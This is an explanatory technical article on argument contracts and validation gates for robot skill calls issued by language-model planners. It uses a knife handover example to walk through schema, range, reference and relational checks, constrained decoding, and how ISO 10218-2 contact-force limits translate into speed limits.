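# Argument contracts on robot skill calls: limits on force, speed, object type and orientation

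## What is a contract on the arguments of a robot skill call?

A robot skill is a prepared routine, such as picking up a cup or pouring from a bottle, that other software can start by name. Engineers who connect a large language model to a robot usually have the model act through skills. The model reads an instruction and a description of the scene, chooses a skill, and fills in its arguments, which are details such as which object to take and how fast to move. A skill call is one request to run a skill with a value for each argument. An argument contract states the conditions that those values must meet. A gate, which is ordinary software between the model and the robot, checks every call against the contract. It accepts, changes or refuses the call before anything moves.

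### Skills and the planners that call them

A robot's skills together form its skill library. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for robots that drive around and handle objects, the library holds navigate, pick, place, push and wipe, and every skill takes an object's identifier and estimated position. *OpenGo* (2026) takes a similar approach with a robot dog. Its language model can output only an ordered list of skills with their parameters, all from a set the developers have already validated, not a stream of motor commands.

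A common definition, which *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) takes from reinforcement learning, gives a skill three parts: a condition for starting, a control law that turns sensor readings into motion, and a condition for stopping. The control law has to run many times a second, which is too fast for a large language model. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *ForceHarness* that a model behind a web interface needs seconds for each decision, while contact forces change much faster, so their twelve force skills regulate force without the model. For the skill that searches for a hole, the model sets the pressing force, the width of the search area and the depth at which the part counts as inserted. The routine then spirals across the surface until the part drops in. The model can influence that motion only through the values it chose beforehand,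 which is why a contract on those values is worth writing.

A language model acting as a planner can use a skill library in two ways. It can issue one structured call, wait for the result and decide again. Thea, the robot system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works this way, with exactly one call per turn, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. The model can instead write a program that combines skill calls with loops, conditions and arithmetic. Liang and colleagues introduced this approach in *Code as Policies*.

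*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared deciding after every call with writing a program in advance, using the same tools on five simulated tasks, with two models and 25 episodes for each model in each style. Deciding after every call succeeded in 56% of episodes, and programs written in advance succeeded in 24%. A good part of that gap comes from one task, swapping blocks, without which the averages are 47.5% and 27.5%. The programs also ran to the end without consulting the model, so the result is evidence against fixed programs more than against code in general. The difference that matters for a contract is that a single call arrives with its values already set, whereas a program may compute a speed halfway through its run.

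### Handing over a knife

Take a skill for giving an object to a person:

`hand_over(object, recipient, speed, grip_force, presented_part)`

Someone asks a kitchen robot for the knife, and the planner produces `hand_over(knife_2, person_1, 0.2, 15, "handle")`, where 0.2 is the speed in metres per second and 15 is the force in newtons.

Any of these values can be wrong. The planner may have invented the name `knife_2`, or the name may refer to the cleaver when the person wanted the paring knife. The recipient may be a child standing next to the cook. A speed that is harmless for a sponge can bring a blade to a person's hand before they can move it away. If the grip force is too low, the knife can swing or drop, and if it is too high, the person has to tug until the knife comes free with a jerk. If the last argument is "blade", the skill will push the edge into the person's palm even if it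 works perfectly.

### Preconditions, promises and blame

The term "contract" comes from software engineering. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed that every routine should have an explicit agreement with the code that calls it, a method he named design by contract. A precondition is what the caller must ensure is true before the routine starts. A postcondition is what the routine must make true by the time it ends, provided that the precondition held. For a square-root routine, the precondition may be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the square of the result is close to the input.

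This division also determines which code is at fault. If the precondition is false, the error is in the calling code, and the routine doesn't have to meet its postcondition. If the precondition held but the postcondition fails, the error is in the routine. By that rule, a call to move a knife at 2 m/s is the planner's error, but if a correct call ends with the knife on the floor, the error is in the skill.

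The analogy with Meyer's contracts is imperfect. Developers often turn off his checks once a program has passed its tests, because a calling routine that has been fixed won't make the same mistake again. A robot's planner composes a new call each time, so the checks on its calls have to stay on.

A robot's skill call can also go wrong because of perception, even when the planner and the skill both meet the contract. The scene record, the robot's stored list of perceived objects with their classes and poses, may list the knife as a spatula. The planner then passes a valid identifier, and the skill does exactly what its contract specifies for spatulas. A square-root routine checks its actual input, whereas a robot often checks an estimate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore allows a condition to be unknown as well as true or false. If it is unknown,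 the robot looks again or refuses the call.

### A skill contract in PROSKILL

Robotics has its own languages for writing such contracts. *Proskill* (Ingrand, 2024) presents one, PROSKILL, and illustrates it with a drone's takeoff skill. The skill takes a height and a duration, which must both be floating-point numbers. It has four preconditions: the drone is not already moving, it is on the ground, its battery is good, and its estimate of its own position is valid. If any precondition is false, the skill returns without sending a command.

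While the drone climbs, the system keeps checking an invariant, a condition that must stay true for the whole action. The motion must remain under control and the battery must not become critical. If either part fails, the skill interrupts the takeoff. The action must also last between one and three seconds, or the system raises an error. The postcondition for success is that the drone is in the air. The postcondition for one kind of failure is that the drone is on the ground, and for the other that it is airborne and unsafe. PROSKILL checks these outcomes but does not enforce them, which is reasonable because software cannot guarantee that a drone is flying.

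All four preconditions concern the state of the drone, and none of them restricts the height or the duration. The height must be a floating-point number, which rules out a word but allows 500 metres or minus two metres. If the duration means what its name suggests, a request for a ten-second takeoff would also satisfy every precondition and fail only after three seconds. This gap is tolerable when a programmer writes the mission by hand and picks a sensible height, but it is more serious when a language model supplies the number.

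A contract for the knife would therefore need a part that the takeoff example lacks. In outline, with numbers that serve only as examples:

```
hand_over(object, recipient, speed, grip_force, presented_part)

  arguments       speed is at most 0.25 m/s
                  grip_force is between 10 and 25 N
                  if object is a knife, presented_part is "handle"
  state           the gripper holds object
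                  recipient is within reach
  during motion   recipient's hand stays clear of the blade
  afterwards      recipient holds object, and the gripper is empty
```

### Four places to put a limit

Only the first group of lines in that outline is strictly an argument contract. The others belong to different mechanisms, and a fourth kind of limit is in the robot's controller, below the skill.

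| Kind of limit | What it can see | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Argument condition | The values in the call, plus the scene record when a value names an object | Once, before the motion |
| State condition | Current readings and estimates of the robot and the scene | Once, before the motion |
| Monitor | Measurements that keep arriving, such as contact or distance to a person | Repeatedly, during the motion |
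| Controller limit | Joint positions, speeds and forces | In every control cycle, whichever skill is running |

An argument condition such as "the speed is at most 0.25 m/s" gives the same result whenever the gate checks it. In *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching and adapting robot skills, the tool that sets contact force accepts values from 5 to 30 newtons, and the software tests the value before it runs the tool. Such a test is limited because it covers only what is in the call. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a typical division, in which a call carries object references and a few bounded numbers, while poses, joint angles, collision checks and trajectories stay inside the motion-planning software. A gate that checks only the call therefore cannot detect whether the arm will sweep the knife past someone's face.

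A state condition such as "the gripper is empty" can be true now and false a second later. Designers often check it in the same pass as the arguments. The software in *VoiceGuard* (2026), which drives a wheelchair-mounted arm from spoken requests, applies five checks to each call. Some cover the call itself, such as whether its fields are complete and its speed and reach are within limits. Another covers whether the controller is ready and the target is in view. Combining these checks is convenient, but their failures need different fixes. A planner can correct an excessive speed by sending a smaller number, but it cannot bring a hidden object into view by changing a number in the call.

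State conditions also differ in how strictly they are enforced. In Thea, the model reads in a tool's plain-text description that the target should be within reach and the gripper empty, but it may misjudge either condition. Wang and colleagues check movements of the robot's base with code that the model cannot skip. The code takes a new reading of the distance to obstacles and can block or shorten the movement. They leave force limits and safety around people as open problems, and a knife handover needs both.

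The gate checks a call before the arm moves, so once the arm is moving, only a monitor can react to the person who reaches forward too early. How much the monitor helps depends on how often it checks. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a supervising program reviews the running command twice a second, and a separate safety check runs 50 times a second. At 0.25 m/s, a knife travels 12.5 centimetres between checks at the slower rate and 5 millimetres at the faster one. A monitor can also impose fixed limits on the motion, regardless of the call's arguments. *LabGuard* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, keeps the tip of the arm inside a box-shaped workspace and limits every joint to 80% of its maximum speed.

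The lowest-level limits belong to the robot's own controller or to software directly above it. Many arms accept a target position and pull the hand towards it like a spring, so the force on the surroundings is roughly the stiffness *K* times the distance between hand and target. Sun and colleagues show that software can limit this force by keeping the target within a distance *L* of the hand, so that the force cannot rise much above *K* × *L*. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and an *L* of 2 centimetres, that is about 20 newtons. A fixed guard beneath the skills also caps force, speed and workspace, and the model cannot change it. But a limit on force or joint speed applies equally to a sponge and a knife, because nothing at this level represents what the gripper is holding or which end points at the person. A check can refuse "blade" only if it has access to the object's class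 and the `presented_part` argument.

A robot needs a way to stop that is separate from the checks on its skill calls. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that connects language-model agents to robots, uses one piece of code to check each call against speed limits and a list of permitted interfaces. It also has an independent emergency stop that works whatever the agent does.

### What recent papers mean by "contract"

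Builders of software agents commonly use "skill" to mean a file of reusable guidance that the model reads. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that naming a capability in such guidance does not grant permission to use it. Wang and colleagues also use "skill" in this sense. For them "a tool is a contract" and "a skill is advice", so the tools in Thea correspond to what most roboticists call skills.

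Some papers use "contract" more broadly, and some of these contracts place no limit on the caller's values. The geometric contract in *ManiSkillFormer* (2026) lists what perception must supply before a skill can run, such as two named grasp points and an acceptable direction for the surface. In *VASO* (2026), a semantic contract combines a text template for plans with a function that labels the robot's behaviour for logical analysis, but does not include the logical rules. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), which concerns software agents, has a language model write the contracts and instructs it to "assume no prerequisite from the caller". That instruction nearly reverses Meyer's bargain, although the output format still has a field for preconditions.

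Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *ECM Contracts*, use contracts to check before deployment whether separately published robot modules will work together. In one example, a handover module takes the object's position relative to the camera, but the grasping module outputs it relative to the robot's base. Inspecting the five arguments of `hand_over` would not reveal this mismatch. On two collections of documented bugs, their checker predicted 10 of 32 integration failures in one and 10 of 16 in the other, while the simpler checks they tried predicted at most 19%. It raised no false alarms on the sound combinations. This is decent evidence that written interface assumptions catch real faults between modules, but the study does not test whether a checker would stop a dangerous speed in an individual call.

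*SkillHarness* (2026), on walking robots, comes closer to an argument contract. Each skill's contract includes bounds on its parameters and rules about which commands may change in which phase of a movement. The execution contract in *DynaHarness* also requires every command to be "bounded", but the bounds there are a budget of steps, a time-limited permission to act and a running safety check, not a maximum force.

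*Physical AI* gives the fullest example of a contract, for moving a capped vial between two holders in a laboratory. The contract specifies the inputs, including the coordinate frame and calibration version, and preconditions such as an empty destination. It reserves the arm and the space it will cross, and sets time limits. It also requires evidence that the right vial is in the destination, the source is empty, and nothing is left in the gripper before the move counts as complete. If the result of the call is lost, the robot must look again before it retries, since the vial may already have arrived. The example is a design illustration, and its limits are symbols that each laboratory would have to replace with numbers for its own robot, payload and procedure.

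## How is a skill call checked before the robot moves?

A gate tests a skill call in steps, starting with checks that need only the call and ending with checks that need a model of the room. For `hand_over`, it checks argument types and required fields, then numerical ranges, then whether the named object and person exist, and then any rules that link arguments. If the call passes, a motion planner looks for a path and checks it for collisions.

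The full contract for the example has four groups of conditions. It lets the robot move ordinary objects at up to 0.5 m/s and keeps the 0.25 m/s limit for knives. The numbers are only examples.

```
hand_over
  types       object           text
              recipient        text
              speed            number, in m/s
              grip_force       number, in newtons
              presented_part   "handle", "blade" or "body"
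              all five fields required, no others allowed

  ranges      0.05 <= speed <= 0.50
              10 <= grip_force <= 25

  references  object is in the scene record
              recipient is in the scene record, with class person

  relations   if class(object) is knife:
                  speed <= 0.25
                  presented_part is "handle"
```

The call `hand_over(knife_2, person_1, 0.2, 15, "handle")` meets all of these conditions. Each call below changes one of its values and fails at a different step.

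| Step | Call | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | `hand_over(knife_2, person_1, "slowly", 15, "handle")` | The speed is a word |
| Range check | `hand_over(knife_2, person_1, 2.0, 15, "handle")` | No object may move at 2 m/s |
| Reference check | `hand_over(knife_7, person_1, 0.2, 15, "handle")` | The scene record has no `knife_7` |
| Relational check | `hand_over(knife_2, person_1, 0.4, 15, "handle")` | 0.4 m/s is acceptable for a cup but not for a knife |
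| Motion planning | `hand_over(knife_2, person_2, 0.2, 15, "handle")` | Every path to `person_2` runs through an open cupboard door |

The type check catches "slowly" without any information about kitchens or knives. It also catches a missing argument, which a skill might otherwise fill with a default such as "blade". The contract also forbids extra fields, because if the planner adds `max_force: 12` and the skill ignores it, later steps of the plan may rely on a limit that was never applied.

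Range checks catch values that have the right type but make no physical sense. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes language models that write well-formed calls for a microscope stage tilt of 95° or a negative exposure time. The paper's server accepts tilts between −80° and 80° and exposures between a millisecond and a minute. For any other value, it returns an error that names the field and the limit, and it doesn't pass the call to the microscope's own software. Dos Reis and Dravid tested the server only against a simulated microscope, and they describe it as providing "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety".

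A reference check confirms that a name in a skill call refers to a known object or place, but not that the object is where the plan needs it. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), a language model writes behaviour trees, which are branching plans that set out what a robot does after each success or failure. Before a tree runs, software on the robot checks that every step uses an existing skill and that the parameters come from a list of known objects, rooms and locations. The list does not record which object is in which room, so a plan to fetch snacks from the pantry passes even if the pantry has none. That is right when the robot is meant to search for them. Before the robot hands over `knife_2`, a separate test of its state must confirm that the gripper is holding the knife.

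The relational check uses the result of the reference check. The gate looks up `knife_2`, finds that its class is knife, and applies the lower speed limit. It could not do this for `knife_7`, which has no entry and therefore no class.

Motion planning then needs positions as well as names. The motion planner searches for joint angles that bring the handle to the person's hand, plans a path to them from the arm's current position, and checks that path against stored shapes of the surrounding objects. The check only detects contact between shapes, so a path that takes the blade within a centimetre of someone's wrist passes unless the designer has added a margin around people.

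### Does the order matter?

A call must pass every check, so for a fixed scene record, the gate accepts the same calls whatever order it runs the checks in. The order affects how long checking takes, since comparing two numbers is much faster than planning a path. It also affects which error the gate returns when a call has several faults.

*VoiceGuard* checks speed, step size and reach last, after the fields, the target, whether the task is authorised and whether the arm is ready. The system asks the user a question if an argument is missing or ambiguous, and rejects the call for any other fault. Because of this order, it responds to "bring that" by asking about the object, even if the requested speed is also too high. In a test with 60 spoken commands, 55 led to the expected call, question or silence. That score also depends on how the language model interpreted the commands, so it does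 not measure the checks alone.

### Why a schema is not enough

Most models write their calls in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing the structure of such data, and *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) uses thousands of real schemas to compare the software that enforces it. Types, required fields, lists of permitted words and fixed ranges each take a keyword or two:

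```
"speed": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.05, "maximum": 0.50}
```

The knife rule is harder. JSON Schema does have keywords for "if" and "then", but they test only the data in the call, and the call contains the name `knife_2`, not the class knife. The class is in the scene record, which a schema has no means of consulting. The gate therefore needs a few lines of ordinary code:

```
item = scene[call.object]
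limit = 0.25 if item.object_class == "knife" else 0.50
if call.speed > limit:
    refuse("speed", limit)
```

If the planner passed the object's class as a sixth argument, the schema could test it, but a planner that labelled a knife "spatula" would then get the spatula's higher speed limit. It is better for the software to build a new schema whenever the scene changes, with a separate branch for each object present, although the schema will be out of date whenever the scene record is. Neither approach can enforce a rule that relates two numbers in the call, such as "the grip force must be at least 40 times the speed", because standard JSON Schema has no arithmetic between fields.

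### Refinement types

Programming-language researchers have a formal version of such rules. An ordinary type states what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number. A refinement type adds a condition that the value must satisfy. In the usual notation, the basic speed argument has the type

```
speed : { v : number | 0.05 <= v <= 0.50 }
```

which reads "a number v such that v is between 0.05 and 0.50". The condition may also mention an earlier argument, and this is how the knife rule becomes part of the type:

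```
object : { o : name   | o is in scene }
speed  : { v : number | 0.05 <= v <= limit(class(object)) }

limit(knife) = 0.25      limit(any other class) = 0.50
```

Before the program runs, a type checker tries to prove that every call meets the conditions. Liquid Haskell, an extension of the Haskell language, does this with an automatic solver for logical formulas. If a programmer has written 0.4 as the speed for an object known to be a knife, the checker can reject the program.

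A language model supplies its values only while the robot is running, so a type checker can't prove anything about them in advance, but it can prove that the program tests them before using them. Inside a branch that begins "if the speed is at most the limit for this object", the number has the refined type, and the program may pass it to `hand_over`. If the program passes the number to `hand_over` outside that branch, it fails to compile. The type ensures that the program includes the test, which stops the robot from moving a knife too fast at run time.

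The proof is still only as good as the scene record: for a knife recorded as a spatula, `limit` returns 0.50.

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) applies such conditions to C programs while a model is still writing them. In one example, the model has begun a function that divides 16 by a variable. The system lets the model use the variable as a divisor only if the code so far establishes that it is not zero. A solver decides this, with placeholders for the parts of the program not yet written. If the solver cannot reach an answer, the system can block the next piece of text to be safe, or let the model continue and settle the matter later. A requirement that speed stay below a limit is the same sort of condition as a requirement that a divisor not be zero, but the paper did not test robot programs.

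### Checks during generation, at dispatch and inside the skill

AGDecode is an elaborate form of constrained decoding, which enforces rules while the model produces its output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero and samples from the rest (*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, 2026). The model therefore cannot write a call that breaks the rules.

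Some commercial services guarantee that a model's tool calls will match a schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guarantees that the model will not omit a required field or invent a value outside a fixed list, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* makes a similar guarantee. On such a service, the model could not give "slowly" as a speed if the schema required a number.

A model using structured output can often still generate a speed above the schema's limit, such as 2 m/s. dottxt, a company that sells its own structured-output software, lists the schema keywords `minimum` and `maximum` as supported by OpenAI and Gemini but not by Anthropic. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* and AWS documentation confirm that Claude models on their platforms don't support them. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a helper function that moves an unsupported limit into the field's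 description, where the model can read it but nothing enforces it. A developer who assumes that the service enforces the whole schema would therefore have no range check.

The AWS list does include fixed lists of numbers, so a designer could replace the unrestricted speed argument with a choice of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m/s. The model could then not write a speed above 0.5 m/s. This loses some precision, but a handover hardly needs it.

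Robot-specific grammars can also let unsafe values through. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model controls an arm by writing its movements as signed decimal numbers. The grammar blocks missing signs and badly formed decimals, but it doesn't check whether the distance is safe.

Even when a call is formatted perfectly, the model still chooses the argument values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of enforcing the schema on a public test of function calling. A Llama model and a Mistral model already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples of calls that remain wrong,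 in which the function name and types are valid but the argument values are incorrect.

A schema can also list the object names currently in the scene record, which makes `knife_7` impossible to write, but this may do harm. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a fixed list of tool names can remove the option of calling no tool, and the same could happen with objects. If someone asks for scissors and the list contains only `knife_2` and `cup_1`, a model that has to produce a call must name one of them, and the robot gets a valid call for the wrong object. Without the list, the model might have written `scissors_1`, which the reference check would have refused. The designer can avoid this problem by adding a "none of these" value or by letting the model reply with a question.

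Constrained decoding can enforce preconditions too. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, track the effects of the plan so far and block any action whose precondition is false, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher. They tested several versions with the model Llama 3 8B on 342 simulated household tasks:

| Constraint during generation | Plans that ran to the end | Tasks achieved |
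|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Format, preconditions, order and goal | 97.7% | 90.4% |

When only the format was enforced, the model drifted towards the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. Preconditions don't account for all of the large gain in the last row, because the constraints also included the task's goal. Searching the permitted actions without a language model achieved 83.8%.

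Some of the conditions in `hand_over` would be difficult to check with Meta-Ctrl because its rules have to fit a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which rules out arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities. Its guarantee also holds only for the robot's estimate of its state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that rules can also be too strict. On one benchmark, their fixed assumptions about what can be done with each object rejected 17% of the reference plans.

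The gate can test all four groups of conditions at dispatch, just before it passes the call to the robot, because the values are complete and the scene record is available. The check also stays the same if the developer changes the model. Its weakness is that many skills depend on the same code and table of limits. For example, if an engineer enters the knife limit in centimetres per second, as 25 instead of 0.25, the relational check accepts any speed. Only the general range check remains, so a knife can move at 0.5 m/s, twice the intended limit.

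A check inside the skill covers calls that never pass through the gate. For example, a skill called `serve_meal` might run `hand_over` directly, or an engineer might start `hand_over` from a test script. For software agents, *Formal Skill* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these positions. A schema gives the model the valid arguments, code can reject the call just before it runs, and the code that performs the action validates the arguments again. Relying only on checks inside the skills would be risky in a large library, because each skill's programmer would have to remember every rule.

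The effect of a fault depends on where it occurs. If the decoding rules contain an error, malformed calls and invented names reach the gate, which can still reject them. If the gate contains an error, a well-formed call with a dangerous value reaches the skill, and only a repeated check in the skill will stop it. If the skill converts the speed wrongly, a call that passed every check produces a fast motion. No test of the arguments can detect that error, so the robot depends on its monitors and controller limits.

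### A pouring robot with three stages of validation

Wenhao Hong, Lan Wei and Dandan Zhang at Imperial College London tested a gate of this kind on a real arm in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026). Their system takes requests such as "pour the water into the cup on the right". A depth camera and detection software locate the objects. The planner, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the objects' names and classes as text, not the image.

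If a request is ambiguous, the planner may inspect the scene or ask the user, but it cannot use the tools that move the arm. If the ambiguity remains, the task stops. Once the source and the target are clear, the system follows a task graph, a fixed sequence of picking up, moving, pouring and putting down.

Each tool call then goes through three stages of validation. Schema validation checks the required fields and data types. Range validation checks the physical parameters, and referential validation checks that the named objects are in the scene. The paper defines the pouring tool as follows:

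```
target     is in the scene
tilt       is between 0 and a fixed maximum
duration   is a positive number
```

The definition sets no upper limit on duration, so a request to pour for an hour satisfies it. According to the paper's text, however, range validation keeps the duration within set bounds, so the software may have a maximum that the formula omits. The motion stage also limits how long the arm holds each tilt. The definition contains no relational rule, and the same staged pouring motion is used for water, coffee beans and eggs.

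A call that passes goes to a motion-planning template. For a pick, the template generates possible grasps, discards those the arm cannot reach, and plans the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift. The system replays the whole motion in its model of the scene before sending anything to the arm. The model represents objects as simple cylinders at their estimated positions, which can be wrong. In a separate test with fruit, the arm succeeded in nine of ten trials. In the tenth, a position error near the edge of the camera's view led to a collision, although the planned motion had passed the collision check.

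Hong, Wei and Zhang tested pouring with ten physical trials of each of four tasks. They compared the full system with a hand-written script and with the same language model without the task graph. They also removed two recovery features from the full system. Retry plans again after a failure, and the safe pose is a known clear position the arm returns to between risky stages.

| Task | Full system | Scripted policy | No task graph | No safe pose | No retry |
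|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pour | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Complex scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The script did better by one trial on the easiest task but failed nine of ten trials in the complex scene. Removing retry reduced performance the most. Many failures on this robot were temporary, such as a grasp the arm could not reach, and a second attempt with another grasp often succeeded. With only ten trials per cell, the individual figures are rough. For example, without retry, the system did better with several sources than with one, probably by chance.

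These results provide little evidence about argument checking. The language model without the task graph still had schema validation and the motion checks, as did the versions without retry or the safe pose. The script used no language model. No condition let the planner's calls through unchecked, so the gap between 72.5% and 47.5% measures the effect of a fixed sequence of actions, not of the gate. The paper also doesn't report how many calls each validation stage refused. Claude Sonnet 4 may have written so few bad calls for these tasks that the gate rarely had one to refuse.

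*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for electricity-grid control rooms. When it was tested without schema validation, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached execution. This is direct evidence that schema validation stops calls that nothing else in that system would stop. However, the result covers only malformed requests. A call to move a knife at 0.4 m/s is well-formed, so the result doesn't show whether a relational check would stop it. To measure the effect of the relational check on a robot, researchers would have to run the same planner in simulation with and without the knife rule and count how often a blade moved too fast.

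## How are force and speed limits set, and what do they guarantee?

Most published limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from experiments on pain. Researchers press a small metal block against a volunteer's hand, arm or chest until it begins to hurt, and record the force. A simple collision model then converts that force into a maximum speed for the robot. Its speeds for rounded objects are plausible, but it doesn't extend to blades, so the 0.25 m/s knife limit in the example contract needs a different justification.

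### Force and pressure limits in ISO 10218-2

Force and speed limits usually come from ISO 10218-2, an international standard for installing industrial robots safely. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work next to people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits moved unchanged into Annex M of the standard.

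The annex limits both force and pressure, which is force divided by the area of contact. A push of 100 newtons creates far more pressure through a screw head than through a padded arm, because the screw head touches less than one square centimetre and the arm touches many. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the force limit usually matters for large or padded surfaces, and the pressure limit for edged tools and workpieces.

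Clamped and free contact have separate limits. In clamped contact, the robot traps a body part against something, such as a hand against a worktop. In free contact, the body part can move away. The limits for free contact are mostly twice as high, but they cover only the first half-second. The forces below for the hand come from *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). The rest come from a test-report template by Fraunhofer (2022), a German research organisation.

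| Body region | Clamped contact | Free contact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | none permitted | 65 N |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 300 N |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 280 N |

Fraunhofer's limit of zero for the face means the robot must not be able to trap a head. Zanella and colleagues use 65 N for the face in both clamped and free contact. Pressure limits vary within a body region. Fraunhofer lists 190 N/cm² for clamped contact and 380 N/cm² for free contact over the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side.

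The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The evidence for the force limits is weaker. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the limits for blunt contact are preliminary estimates from older literature. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* gives some support for the doubling for free contact, reporting that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in a brief impact as in a slow squeeze.

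ISO/TS 15066 bases its limits on the onset of pain, which usually comes well before injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* explains that the specification uses the third quartile of the measured thresholds, a level at which three-quarters of the volunteers have already begun to feel pain. The study also measured pain onset and got lower values than the specification's. It then tested the most pain that people could bear, and found minor bruises in only a very few of them. A robot that stays within the limits may therefore hurt a healthy adult, but it is unlikely to cause more than a bruise if the contact surface is rounded.

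The limits also apply to a single contact. Zanella and colleagues note that current standards barely address sustained or repeated loading, such as when a robot guides someone's arm for an hour.

### Where the limits apply

ISO marks Annex M as informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Annex C, which covers how reliable the safety functions must be, is normative, so an installation that claims to follow the standard has to comply with it. The main text has clauses on limiting power and force and on verifying biomechanical limits. A designer could therefore justify different numbers from those in Annex M, but could not leave contact out of the assessment.

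IBF Solutions reports that ISO's standard has been harmonised under the EU Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, so an installation that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European edition ties this presumption to the normative clauses, so meeting the numbers in Annex M does not create that presumption.

The standard covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. ISO's exclusions include household products, service robots that the public can reach, and any site open to the public or to non-working adults. A robot that hands knives to people in a family kitchen is therefore outside the standard. The same robot handing knives to staff in a closed factory canteen might be covered, although the standard excludes hazards from processing food.

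For a home robot, the closest equivalent is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It requires the designer to assess the risks of the particular robot and its users. Annex M is a reasonable starting point, but its data from healthy adults cannot establish a safe force for a child or a frail person. The designer can also use test methods from ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023), which is for professional robots but allows its methods to be used for others where appropriate.

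### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

A contract on `speed` needs a limit in metres per second, but Annex M's limits are in newtons and newtons per square centimetre. ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to these limits by treating a collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the soft tissue.

Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. Before the collision, only the robot moves, at speed *v*. As it presses into the tissue, it slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. At that instant the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed. The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the difference is in the compressed tissue:

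```
energy in the tissue = ½ × μ × v²

where  1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body
```

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring of stiffness *k* under a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal, with the largest permitted force in place of *F*, gives the speed limit:

```
v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)
```

If the contact area is small, the pressure limit may allow less force than the force limit does. The permitted force is then the permitted pressure times that area.

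For example, suppose a light robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a person's hand. ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, and its stiffness is 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 0.52 kg, and each metre per second of speed produces about 198 N of force. With a limit of 280 N, the robot may move at up to 1.4 m/s.

A rod held by the robot might touch the person's hand over only 0.1 cm². If the hand tolerates the same 380 N/cm² as the nearby forearm bone, the permitted force is then 38 N and the permitted speed falls to 0.19 m/s.

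If a worktop stops the hand from moving away, the hand behaves like a very large mass, and μ becomes the full 4 kg of the robot. Each metre per second of speed then produces about 548 N of force, and the lower limits for clamped contact also apply.

| What touches the hand | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| A blunt object, under the force limit | 1.4 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| A rod with 0.1 cm² of contact, under the pressure limit | 0.19 m/s | 0.035 m/s |

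ISO/TS 15066 treats the clamped case more leniently. It lowers the permitted force but keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still recoil, which allows the blunt object to move at 0.71 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that this can underestimate the risk and that the calculation should use the robot's mass alone. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) also uses the robot's mass alone for an arm that descends towards a table and may trap a hand there. This reasoning is sound because a trapped hand cannot recoil, and it applies in kitchens, where an arm could trap a hand against a worktop.

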